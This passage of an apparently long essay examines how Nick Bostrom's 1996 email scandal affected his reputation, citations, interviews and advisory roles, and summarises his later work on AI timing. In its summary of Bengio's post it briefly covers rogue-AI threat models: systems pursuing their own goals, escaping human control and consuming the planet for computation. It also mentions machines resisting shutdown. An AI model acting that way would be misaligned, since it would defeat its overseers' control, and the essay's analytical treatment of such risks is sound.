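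The comments under CEA's statement give this worry some support. Several members began to debate race and IQ, and one cited a survey in which 84 percent of intelligence researchers attributed group differences at least partly to genes. Another member checked the figures and found that the organisers had approached 1,345 people and received 265 responses, but only 86 people, about 6 percent of those approached, had answered the question about Black and white Americans. The respondents had also chosen the blog of Steve Sailer, a writer known for his claims about race, as the most accurate source of reporting on intelligence research. The survey was therefore not reliable evidence of what experts in general believed.

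It is embarrassing that members of a movement devoted to careful evidence relied on such a survey for a claim this damaging. But another member found the flaw and explained it in the same discussion, as should happen in a community with good standards. One long thread is not enough to show which kind of member was more typical.

Habryka drew the opposite lesson about trust. He wrote that he trusted people more if they did not spend much of their energy on "a completely clean public image". Somebody willing to say unpopular things about race may also be willing to say them about AI, whose dangers were an unpopular subject in the 2000s. But willingness to offend is evidence of candour rather than accuracy. Bostrom's 1996 sentence was both offensive and badly supported, so it is a poor reason to trust people who shock us.

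If the movement does choose its authorities badly, outsiders should be less impressed that so many of its members worry about AI, since some may have taken the worry on trust from the same few people. This would not weaken the arguments themselves, and the agreement of people such as Yoshua Bengio, who came to the subject from mainstream AI research, would count for just as much.

### What silence can show

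The proposal to replace Bostrom includes reactions from Oxford, FHI's staff, a funder and other research centres, but none from an AI laboratory. This silence is difficult to interpret. A laboratory might say nothing because its researchers thought the scandal did not affect Bostrom's arguments, because it had never relied on him, or because its press office saw no reason to get involved in somebody else's scandal.

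A donor to GiveDirectly who did not belong to the movement wrote under CEA's statement that they would have taken its silence as "a tacit condonation". That was a reasonable view, because CEA shared a building with FHI and regarded Bostrom as one of the movement's leading thinkers, so people would expect it to comment. The same inference would be much weaker for a company with no such connection to him.

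Individual employees may also have had reasons to keep quiet. One commenter said that CEA staff needed permission from its leaders to speak publicly on controversial subjects. The former FHI employee who supported replacing Bostrom found it very stressful to say so, partly because Bostrom had once hired them. Another commenter claimed that all the recent FHI staff they knew wanted him to step down but were uncomfortable saying it directly. Someone who had worked there from 2018 to 2020 replied that they had never heard anyone say so at the time.

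Silence among his colleagues is therefore poor evidence of loyalty. A laboratory's silence also does not show that its researchers accepted the argument of *Superintelligence* or had stopped accepting it. At most, it suggests that the laboratory saw no need to distance itself from him publicly.

### Hostile coverage of the closure

FHI's closure in April 2024 startled its many admirers, according to Ough, who credited its researchers with having "alerted the world to grave dangers". Some newspaper coverage was much harsher, including an article on the Guardian's website about the institute's "toxic and contested legacy", with "eugenics on steroids" in the headline.

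The member who shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of it was unfair and expected it to put some readers off effective altruism and longtermism. The member quoted the podcaster Sam Harris, who had said that Bankman-Fried's example did not show that the ideas about existential risk were wrong. Harris was talking about FTX, but the same reasoning applies to the email.

The replies mostly discussed how much harm the article would do. One commenter called it a string of barely connected anecdotes that would persuade nobody. Another found it very concerning because a reader who had never heard of effective altruism would have no other information to weigh it against. That commenter wanted somebody credible to write a balanced reply, which could mention that Ord lives frugally and gives away much of his income.

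A third commenter chose not to open the article, guessed that it would cite Torres or Gebru, and recommended an essay attacking Torres's honesty. Supporters had complained of the same mistake when critics dismissed Bostrom's ideas because of the email. The proposed reply about Ord would have been fairer to readers but would have defended only the movement's character, not its claims about AI.

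## Citations of the book before and after 2023

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a yearly count of citations to *Superintelligence* that covers the years before and after January 2023, so there is no basis for saying whether citations rose, fell or stayed level after the apology. Someone could build such a count from the records in Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large indexes of academic writing. It should show whether the scandal reduced the book's academic use, because even researchers who never commented on the email had to decide whether to cite the book when they wrote about AI risk.

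### Totals that disagree

The available totals for Bostrom's citations differ widely. His *Curriculum Vitae* gives more than 31,000 academic citations for about 200 publications, without dividing them by year or by work. Rankless' 2025 profile, *Nick Bostrom*, draws on OpenAlex and gives 3,100 citations for 47 papers. The ranking site Academic Influence has an undated page, *Nick Bostrom*, that lists 611 citations for the book and about 8,000 in total for all the works it includes.

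The figures differ partly because the sites use different rules. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. New papers usually take some time to receive their first citation, so yearly counts under this rule would appear to fall in the last few years regardless of what readers thought of Bostrom. The site also files 22 of the 47 papers under astronomy and does not list AI among his recurrent topics, so its total may not include the book. The newest works on Academic Influence's list date from 2022, so its figure of 611 may include no citations from after the apology.

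The records also contain mistakes. Academic Influence splits *The Superintelligent Will* into two entries, lists Brundage's review of *Superintelligence* as a work by Bostrom, and credits him with a paper on how fracture fluid damages permeability. The philosophy archive PhilArchive lists *Superintelligence* as a book that Bostrom edited in 2003. *The History of AI Rights Research*, a 2022 report, notes that Google Scholar's "Cited by" tool sometimes omits works that cite an item.

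Errors that stayed the same each year would have little effect on a comparison between years. But if a citation index merged two records of the book in 2023, or added a publisher's back catalogue that year, the count would jump even if researchers cited the book no more often than before.

Some researchers continued to cite the book after 2023, though individual papers can't show how many others left it out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites both *Superintelligence* and the 2012 paper, and *It's Not the AI* (2025) also cites the book.

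### ChatGPT and the growth of the literature

Even a perfect yearly count would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, about six weeks before the apology. A retrospective on the book's first ten years (Quillette, 2024) described ChatGPT as an example of what Bostrom had called an oracle, a system that answers questions. It attributed legislators' growing attention to the risks mainly to such milestones. People writing about AI in 2023 therefore had a new reason to look up *Superintelligence*, even though they also had a new reason to avoid its author.

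The number of papers that could cite the book was also growing quickly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. At the ten conferences that Silva examined, the total rose from 8,633 in 2022 to 20,160 in 2025. Safety research grew much faster than the rest. Silva's percentages imply about 35 safety papers in 2020 and nearly 1,300 in 2025, so if a constant proportion had cited the book, those citations would have increased more than thirtyfold. The number of citations could therefore double even if the proportion of safety papers citing the book fell sharply.

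*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that publications on AI safety had been increasing since 2016, before ChatGPT was released, and attributed part of the increase to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Any estimate of how often the book would have been cited without the email has to account for that earlier growth as well as the effect of ChatGPT.

Slow publication also makes it hard to see the apology's effect in citations from 2023. Brundage submitted his review of *Superintelligence* in September 2014, and the journal put it online eleven months later. At that pace, an article submitted just before the apology would have appeared in December 2023. Authors can delete a reference while revising, so citations from 2023 are still useful evidence. But for journal articles, 2024 is the first full year in which any resulting drop in citations should be clearly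 visible.

Age also affects how often books and papers are cited. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that yearly citations rise after publication, peak and then decline. Citations of AI-related papers rose and fell faster than those of other papers, although some papers of both kinds were still cited after twenty years. *Superintelligence* was eight and a half years old when Bostrom apologised, and its citations may already have peaked. Newer works also competed with it for citations. *It's Not the AI*, for example, also cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a more recent warning about superhuman AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

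A citation count also does not distinguish hostile citations from friendly ones. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which set out to refute the book's argument, adds as much to the total as an admiring paper would. This matters more after January 2023, because the email gave critics a new reason to write about Bostrom. An article that cites *Superintelligence* as an example of eugenic thinking still adds to the book's count, so a scandal could raise the total while damaging the author's reputation.

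*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* separates core citations from superficial ones for the papers it studies, and the same distinction would help here. A writer can drop the book from a long list of works on AI risk without changing anything else, but not from a three-page discussion of the orthogonality thesis. The book might therefore have lost many passing mentions because of the email while continuing to shape arguments as much as before.

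### Comparing the book with similar works

A better test would compare the book's citations with those of similar works that the events did not affect. Three obvious candidates are Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). All three discuss the dangers of advanced AI for a wide audience, and the EA Forum's page on *Superintelligence* lists the last two as related entries. ChatGPT should have brought readers to these books too, so comparing their citation growth with that of *Superintelligence* would remove much of ChatGPT's effect.

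The following example uses invented figures to show how the comparison works.

| Invented yearly citations | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 1,000 | 1,300 | 30% |
| Average comparator | 500 | 900 | 80% |
| *Superintelligence*, had it grown like the comparators | 1,000 | 1,800 | 80% |

Citations of *Superintelligence* rose by 30 percent, to 1,300 in 2025, while citations of the comparators rose by 80 percent. At the comparators' growth rate, the book would have received 1,800 citations in 2025, so it ended 28 percent below the prediction. Its 30 percent rise therefore doesn't rule out harm from the scandal.

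That gap would still not prove a penalty, because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT multiplied every book's citations by the same factor. If it instead added about the same number to each, *Superintelligence* should have gained 400 citations, as the comparators did, and reached only 1,400. The gap would then shrink to 7 percent. We would need several years of earlier data to see which assumption fits better.

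*Superintelligence* is three to six years older than the other books, and that difference could account for almost all of the gap. If it had already been losing 10 percent a year relative to them before 2023, three more years at that rate would leave it 27 percent behind even without a scandal. Anyone running the test should therefore first check that the books' citations were growing at similar rates before the apology. *The Precipice* came out in 2020, so only two full years of its citations are available for this check.

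The scandal may also have affected citations of the comparators. An author who avoids Bostrom might cite Russell instead, which would lower Bostrom's count and raise Russell's, so the gap between them would overstate Bostrom's loss. Ord and Tegmark have both written papers with Bostrom, and Ord worked at FHI, so the scandal could have reduced their citations too. In that case, the comparison would understate Bostrom's loss.

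The book can also be compared with Bostrom's well-known papers on other subjects, such as the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and how to reason from the fact that we exist to observe the world. ChatGPT was much less relevant to these subjects, but a reader avoiding Bostrom would have as much reason to avoid these papers as the book. If their citations fell relative to those of other philosophy papers of the same age, that would be better evidence that people were avoiding Bostrom than a fall in citations of the book. If only the book had a relative fall, newer books on AI would be a more likely explanation.

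His papers on human enhancement should be considered separately because they are closest to the subject of the email. Readers might avoid them because of their content, and critics might cite them more.

Citation counts for single papers are probably too small to reveal a penalty. Academic Influence's main record for the simulation argument lists 397 citations, or about 20 a year since 2003. A count of that size would commonly vary by four or five from year to year by chance, so nobody could detect a 5 percent penalty, which would be one citation a year. The test would have to combine many of Bostrom's papers.

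If the email reduced citations of the book, the decline should begin after January 2023 and grow as new papers come out. A decline that began in 2021 could not be a result of the email. The effect of Oxford's closure of FHI in April 2024 is harder to isolate, because Gebru and Torres published their First Monday paper that month and Bostrom's next book, *Deep Utopia*, had appeared on 27 March.

Monthly counts of preprints, which authors can post without waiting for a journal, would date any change in citations more precisely than yearly counts of articles. But the release of ChatGPT and the apology came too close together for dates alone to separate their effects, so the test would still depend on the comparators.

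### What happened to other academics

Research on other scandals gives some idea of how large a citation penalty to expect. The largest study considered here, *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, 2023), covers 212 scientists at American research universities who were accused of sexual misconduct in cases that became public between 1998 and 2019. Each case had an outcome that made the allegation more credible, such as an official finding, an admission, a settlement or a resignation. The study tracked citations to 10,697 articles that these scientists had published before their cases became public, and compared each article with up to ten others from the same journal issue.

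This design deals with several of the problems above. Articles from one issue are the same age and usually about related subjects, and the researchers excluded self-citations. They found no sign that the two groups' citations were diverging before the allegations. Afterwards, the scientists' earlier work received about 5.25 percent fewer citations a year than expected from the comparison, and the loss did not seem to fade over the following decade. *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?* (Rion 2025) describes the published version of the study, which covers 210 scientists and reports the same pattern.

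Former coauthors reduced their citations the most, by almost 29 percent. Their other coauthors reduced theirs by 8 percent, and researchers further removed showed no detectable change. Citations fell no more in cases covered by a major American newspaper (5.3 percent) than in other cases (5.4 percent). Widmann and colleagues infer that academics mainly learn about misconduct from one another.

The loss also seemed to vary by field. It was an estimated 0.8 percent in fields where fewer than a fifth of authors were women in 2000, including computer science, and 5.7 percent in other fields. The reported statistics for the smaller estimate are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of about 4 percent.

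*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025, PLOS ONE) compared 15 scholars accused of sexual misconduct with 15 accused of scientific misconduct, such as inventing data. The researchers matched each accused scholar with five others of similar field, rank and total citations. They then removed eight of the matched scholars for having retracted papers, which left 31,941 publications from 18 disciplines. They followed citations for up to ten years before the accusations and three years after.

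Publications by scholars accused of sexual misconduct each lost 2.05 citations a year relative to the matched group. For those accused of scientific misconduct, the loss was 0.74, which could have been chance. This is odd, because suspected fraud, unlike harassment, is a good reason to stop relying on someone's results. But in the full data, the difference between the two kinds of misconduct could also have been chance. It became clear only when the researchers accounted for the number of authors, for instance by leaving out papers with more than seven, where readers are more likely to miss an accused author's name. They therefore conclude only that the penalty for sexual misconduct is at least as large as the penalty for scientific misconduct.

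They also asked 240 academics which of two authors they would rather cite if their papers were equally relevant. Eighty-five percent chose the author accused of sexual harassment over the one accused of fabricating data, which is the reverse of what the citation records suggest. Either academics don't know how they choose their references or they won't admit it. Counting citations would therefore be a better way to measure the email's effect than asking AI researchers whether it had changed what they cite.

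*The Retraction Penalty*, a study of papers that journals had withdrawn, found that a retraction usually reduces citations to the author's earlier work, but not when the author reported the mistake. That exception may not extend to Bostrom, who published his own email but did so under threat of exposure, and who was not correcting an error in his research. According to the study, mistakes that authors report themselves may also be more innocent than others.

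### How far the findings apply to an old email

The conduct in these studies was very different from Bostrom's. Many of the cases involved direct harm to students or colleagues. One scholar in the PLOS ONE study, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, was an astrophysicist who resigned from Berkeley after allegations that he had kissed and inappropriately touched four students. In Widmann and colleagues' study, inappropriate comments were the most serious allegation in only 14 percent of cases, and about 60 percent of all cases ended in resignation. Bostrom had written something offensive 26 years earlier, and Oxford let him return to his duties. A smaller citation penalty therefore seems likely.

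Maimone and colleagues nevertheless expect their result to extend to other misconduct unrelated to a scholar's research, provided people consider it worse than scientific misconduct. Of the 231 members of the public they surveyed, 76 percent said sexual misconduct was worse. Nobody appears to have asked whether people consider racist remarks worse than scientific misconduct, or to have measured how such remarks affect a scholar's citations.

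The email was also more closely related to Bostrom's work than harassment is to astronomy, because he had written about intelligence and how to raise it. Some readers may have stopped citing him because they trusted his judgement on those subjects less, rather than to punish him.

The finding about coauthors is hard to apply to Bostrom. In most of the cases Widmann and colleagues studied, people far from the accused may never have heard the news. But the people who discussed AI risk on the EA Forum heard about Bostrom's email within days, so distance from him may have mattered less. Sandberg, his friend and frequent coauthor, defended him, but that is weak evidence of how his other coauthors reacted.

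*Superintelligence* is also harder to replace as a citation than an ordinary journal article. Scientists can often choose among several papers to support a routine point, but anyone who discusses the orthogonality thesis at length will normally have to mention Bostrom, who named it. Writers who only need a source for the claim that AI might be dangerous, however, have many alternatives.

If Bostrom nonetheless suffered the average loss in Widmann and colleagues' study, 5.25 percent, the book in the invented example would receive about 1,705 citations instead of the predicted 1,800. That accounts for less than a fifth of the shortfall of 500. The book's age, newer competitors or a mistaken assumption about growth would have to explain the rest. A loss of 0.8 percent, the estimate for fields such as computer science, would be about 15 citations, and the yearly count could easily vary by more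 than that by chance.

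## Endorsements, interviews and advisory roles after 2023

Public praise and press coverage are easier to track than citations because each item has a name and a date, but they are also easy to misread. Musk, Gates and Altman praised *Superintelligence* years before the email became public, so their praise, though still quoted, isn't evidence of what they think of Bostrom now. Praise given after January 2023, or a public retraction of earlier praise, is better evidence of the scandal's effect. A mention or a citation may not express any opinion of him.

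### Old praise and new praise

Both critics and admirers have continued to repeat the earlier praise. In The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom's perfect congruence with bigotry* (2023), the columnist Noah Berlatsky quoted Musk's comment that *Superintelligence* was "worth reading" and the forecaster Nate Silver's remark that "every paragraph has, like, six ideas embedded within it". Berlatsky used the quotes to show how influential Bostrom was, and so why his views on race mattered. That May, People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) repeated Altman's praise to make much the same point.

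Two years later, in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai (2025) called Bostrom "beloved" by Musk, Gates and Altman. The pages linked as support predate the scandal, including one from Oxford about Musk's grant. A reader could easily think the sentence describes the three men's current views.

Even the harshest statements from people close to Bostrom's field did not withdraw earlier recommendations of the book or express regret for them. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed by the apology, but neither took back an earlier judgement of his work on AI. People of Color in Tech had every reason to report a retraction by Altman or Musk and did not mention one, which suggests that neither had made a well-known retraction by late May 2023. This is little evidence about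 the years since, because people who lose their admiration for an author seldom announce it and instead quietly stop recommending the book.

Praise for Bostrom since the scandal is easy to find, but most of it concerns him in general or his newer book. Ough called him a "visionary philosopher" in an article about FHI's closure. Ough also wrote the fullest account of the suspension and of the complaints about Bostrom's management, so he offered this praise knowing about both. But he is a journalist, and his praise is not an expert judgement on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

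*Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's 2024 book about how people might live if AI goes well, also drew new praise. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, recommended it in *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* as "a great prompt" for thinking about meaning in a world without today's most pressing problems. Bostrom (2024) lists at least eight honours on his own page for the book, including places among Kirkus Reviews' best books of 2024 and The Information's best AI books of that year, though several of the others are small awards. The praise and awards show that reviewers and judges were still willing to praise Bostrom in public, but someone can enjoy a book about utopia without accepting the five steps of *Superintelligence*.

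Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, while *Deep Utopia* was published by Ideapress, a small independent publisher. Authors change publishers for many reasons, and the move alone does not show that the email had anything to do with it.

### Bengio's reference and Gebru's objection

Yoshua Bengio's case is more informative because he is a leading AI researcher who had once doubted part of Bostrom's argument. On 22 May 2023, four months after the apology, he warned on his blog that people might lose control of advanced AI.

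The argument of Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, covers much of the same ground as *Superintelligence*:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would outdo people, because its copies could pool what each of them had learned and it could read almost the whole internet.
3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals of its own.
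4. Such a system could cause a catastrophe unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people.
5. Nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee, so a dangerous system becomes possible as soon as people learn how to build superintelligence.

Bengio added that understanding and controlling its surroundings helps an agent achieve many different goals, which is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In one of Bengio's examples, a machine turns most of the planet into computing equipment to achieve a goal that people gave it. He relied less than Bostrom on a rapid takeoff. In his simplest scenario, the recipe for a dangerous AI becomes public and a single genocidal person uses it.

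Bengio's nine references do not include Bostrom's book. He cited Russell's *Human Compatible* on the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. The only work by Bostrom on the list is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper which suggests that some future technology might destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom argued there that much stronger preventive policing and global governance would reduce the danger.

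Bengio cited this paper for a remedy he rejected. He wrote that some people see the risk as a reason to consider "a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance of every citizen". He thought it imperative to avoid such paths because they would destroy democracy. The current version of the post adds that a dictatorship probably would not prevent rogue AI, since a government with so much power would concentrate on keeping that power. A copy posted on LessWrong on 23 May, *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs may Arise*, lacks that sentence but already includes the rejection. If anything, Bengio was hard on Bostrom, because stronger global governance need not be a dictatorship.

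Gebru wrote angrily that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle and was "prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom", and reproduced the 1996 email for her followers. "Prominently" is wrong, because Bostrom's name appears only in the reference list, and the one sentence that cites him comes near the end and disagrees with him. She also wrote that people had known there would be "ZERO consequences" for Bostrom, although Oxford was still investigating him.

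Gebru's underlying complaint, that people in AI should stop giving Bostrom a platform, does not depend on these details. Within about two months, The New York Times had interviewed him, the Future of Life Institute had cited him in an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Bengio, who had signed that letter, had cited him too. Even a hostile citation gives Bostrom a platform to some extent, because a reader who has never heard of him learns that a famous scientist thinks he is worth answering. To avoid this, Bengio would have had to attack the surveillance proposal without naming its source, which would also have spared Bostrom the criticism.

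Gebru had better grounds for placing Bengio near the movements she opposes, since he had accepted their central warning about AI, though his remedies gave her less support. He called for a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He also named racism and injustice among the sources of the hatred that might lead someone to build a deadly machine. He wanted governments to reduce wealth inequality, provide food and health care for everyone, and teach children compassion and critical thinking.

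Gebru and Torres had accused longtermists of treating racism as too small a problem to matter. In his post, Bengio treated racism as a possible cause of an AI catastrophe. He accepted the danger but not Bostrom's ranking of harms.

Bostrom may have had little direct influence on Bengio's change of mind. Bengio pointed to recent progress in language models, which suggested to him that superintelligence was closer than most people had expected a year earlier. One commenter under the LessWrong copy gave much of the credit to the AI researcher David Krueger, who had often discussed alignment with Bengio during his doctorate. Another remembered asking Bengio about the danger at a 2014 conference in Montreal. Bengio jokingly asked whether the commenter was a journalist, then said something about how far current systems were from such concerns. If these accounts are right, Bengio heard the argument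 from a colleague and became convinced when the technology improved, and Bostrom's reputation had little to do with it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose first author is Bengio, is one of the papers that still cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after Gebru's objection.

### Interviews and profiles

The interview that Gebru complained about, *What if A.I. Sentience Is a Question of Degree?* (2023), appeared as a New York Times newsletter for subscribers on 12 April 2023, three months after Vice reported the email. The interviewer introduced Bostrom as FHI's director and the author of *Superintelligence*, and asked mainly whether AI systems might be conscious. Neither the version published that day nor its replacement a day later mentions the email, the apology or Oxford's investigation.

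The interview must have taken place after the scandal, because the interviewer asked about the open letter on pausing AI, which came out in late March. Bostrom was probably suspended at the time, depending on when the suspension began. Ough's account of the suspension's terms doesn't include a ban on talking to journalists. The newspaper was correct to call Bostrom the director.

The omission mattered more here than it would have in an interview about the control problem, because Bostrom was discussing which minds deserve moral consideration and how a democracy should count votes if people could copy digital minds by the thousand. Readers had to rely largely on his moral judgement, and some would have wanted to know that his faculty had just condemned his remarks about the intelligence of Black people.

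UnHerd (2023), a British opinion site, published a video interview with Bostrom on 10 November, three months after Oxford's finding. The written introduction again called him FHI's director, credited him with anticipating the rise of AI decades earlier, and did not mention the email. ChatGPT had made Bostrom look prescient, which gave editors a strong reason to invite him whatever they thought of his character.

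By September 2025 the email took up only part of a sentence in Al-Sibai's article. Al-Sibai wrote that Bostrom had been "embroiled in a minor controversy" over a "very racist email", and that FHI had closed the following year in what Bostrom called "death by bureaucracy". Al-Sibai did not claim that one event had caused the other or connect either with Bostrom's views on AI. Most of the rest of the article covered his interview with The London Standard, in which he said that the world seemed to be on track towards human-level AI.

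Al-Sibai's word "minor" fairly describes how much attention the general public paid to the affair, but not the reaction at Oxford or on the Effective Altruism Forum. Al-Sibai was not excusing the email, and called it very racist in the same sentence.

Steven Levy interviewed Bostrom for *Wired* in May 2026 ("Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'"). In his introduction, Levy called Bostrom a "doomer godfather" and did not mention the email. He also wrote that Bostrom "leads" FHI, which had closed two years earlier. Levy apparently did not know about the closure, so he cannot have decided that it was irrelevant to Bostrom's ideas. He may not have known about the email either. We therefore cannot assume that a writer who omits the scandal has considered it and judged it unimportant.

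Levy still asked difficult questions. When Bostrom compared the risk of dying from AI with the certainty of dying anyway, Levy answered that extinction would also mean nobody else would be born. He also doubted that the United States would share the wealth AI might create, because its government already denies services to the poor while rewarding the rich. Bostrom conceded that Levy might be right. Gebru and Torres also worry about who would benefit from advanced AI, but Levy raised the problem without mentioning eugenics or anything Bostrom had written in 1996.

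In July 2026 Bostrom appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience, one of the world's most popular podcasts. Shortform's *#2525* calls him simply a philosopher and summarizes a conversation about when superintelligence might arrive, whether people can align it, and how automation would change their lives. The invitation shows that Bostrom could still reach a mass audience, but it is weaker evidence of his respectability because Rogan often invites guests whom other broadcasters avoid.

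The writers who connected the email with Bostrom's ideas about the future were mostly critics writing in 2023. Berlatsky claimed that Bostrom's concern for digital people in a future simulation was "closely tied" to a belief that some living people are biologically unfit, but he quoted no passage in which Bostrom makes this connection. A person can want moral consideration for digital minds without denying it to any human, so the claim needs more support than Berlatsky gave it.

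These interviews are also a biased sample of editors' opinions of Bostrom, because an editor who considered him disreputable would not have asked for one. They show that he kept his access to large audiences, but not how many invitations he lost.

### Advisory roles

In 2026, biographies of Bostrom still listed him as an adviser to three organisations concerned with AI risk: the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Listing an adviser on a website can be a form of endorsement, because the organisation uses that person's reputation to support its own.

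However, biographies are poor evidence of a current role. The listing for the Cambridge centre comes from magazine articles published around ten years ago, so it does not show whether the centre has kept him since 2023. That centre would be the most interesting of the three to check, because Ó hÉigeartaigh was its acting director when he criticised the apology. Even a current listing would need careful reading, since advisory boards often meet rarely or never, and an organisation may leave a name in place because nobody has reviewed the page. Removing him would be more deliberate, but an organisation could also do that quietly during an ordinary change of advisers.

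### Missing references in recent books and reports

Readers may also look for Bostrom in the most prominent recent works on AI risk, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence, led by Bengio for governments. If such a work doesn't refer to *Superintelligence*, there are several more ordinary explanations than a wish to avoid him.

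Yudkowsky published a chapter on AI risk in 2008, in a collection that Bostrom co-edited, six years before *Superintelligence* came out, so he did not learn about the danger from that book. He and Soares could explain their whole case from their own earlier work. Reports for governments have a different reason to cite other sources, because their readers want to know what current systems can do. In 2014 a writer who thought that machines might resist being switched off had to rely largely on arguments like Bostrom's, but a writer in 2026 can cite experiments on working systems, and would be right to prefer them.

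Bengio's post shows that a missing reference can mislead. Four months after the apology, he made an argument very like Bostrom's without citing *Superintelligence*. He cited another of Bostrom's works in the same post, however, so he was probably not avoiding him. He might have named Bostrom only where he had no substitute, and cited Russell where he did, but that is unlikely because he cited *Superintelligence* itself two years later.

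A text that used a distinctive idea of Bostrom's, such as the orthogonality thesis under that name, without crediting him would be better evidence of avoidance. In 2026, by contrast, Levy described the machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips and traced it to *Superintelligence*.

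## Bostrom's research and the institute's staff after the closure

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* on 27 March 2024, three weeks before Oxford closed FHI. He has since left the university, founded a nonprofit and written mostly about AI. In a 2026 paper he argues that, for people now alive, getting superintelligence soon may be worth a high risk of catastrophe. Few readers of *Superintelligence* would have expected him to argue this, and it is unclear whether the scandal or the closure changed his mind.

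### New work from a new base

*Deep Utopia* is about what would give life meaning if AI had solved every practical problem and nobody's effort was needed for anything. Bostrom had already published an essay, "Letter from Utopia", in 2008. Ough notes that Bostrom's books take years to write, so Bostrom had probably decided to write this one before Torres found the email. It may be his last book, because he thinks shorter projects make more sense when human-level AI is close.

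Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, the nonprofit he founded. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The nonprofit's director, Toby Newberry, came from the circle around FHI and GPI. According to a forum post, *Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"*, the organisation has been a registered company since August 2023. Somebody was therefore preparing a base outside the university in the month Oxford's investigation ended, before the faculty had decided to let FHI's remaining contracts lapse. The suspension may have prompted this, but the hiring freeze, by then about three years old, was a sufficient reason on its own.

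Most of Bostrom's recent papers have appeared as working papers on his own website. This change began before the 2023 apology, so it is not evidence that journals turned him away afterward. His CV lists no journal article dated between 2019 and 2025. The 2025 article, written with Carl Shulman, is about how people could live alongside AI systems that have moral status and political rights, and a version of it was circulating in 2022. The more speculative "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos may have preferences or agreements that bear on how we should develop AI.

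Bostrom's next paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), described a system in which companies build AGI under safety rules set by a government, while people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. One of his reasons for the model, according to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, is that property rights are well tested, whereas a newly designed institution would not be. Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was developing it to compare with other options, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, and not out of great conviction. When a reader objected that people should shut down frontier AI development instead, he answered that he thought AI was more likely to be aligned than shut down.

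### Deaths from waiting and deaths from AI

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) responds to people who want to halt AI development, above all Yudkowsky and Soares. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that a world without superintelligence is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day and he expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

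The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. If everyone died tomorrow, this view would count eight billion deaths but not the loss of the generations that might have followed. In the simplest model, the aim is to maximise the remaining life expectancy of people now alive.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure x, launching is better when

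(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent, so that each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before. Applying that rate to this first choice lowers the limit to about 44 percent, so the 97 percent figure is incomplete without this caveat.

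A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is now 50 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay cuts the risk by five percentage points. In the model, it also costs the lives of about 2.5 percent of the population, who had only an even chance of surviving an immediate launch anyway. Waiting is clearly worthwhile at first. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the people who die waiting had better prospects. The two effects balance when

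risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In this example the balance comes after 9.4 years, when the risk that the launch kills everybody has fallen to about 19 percent. The best policy in the model is to launch then.

The paper gives these waiting times for other assumptions:

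| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
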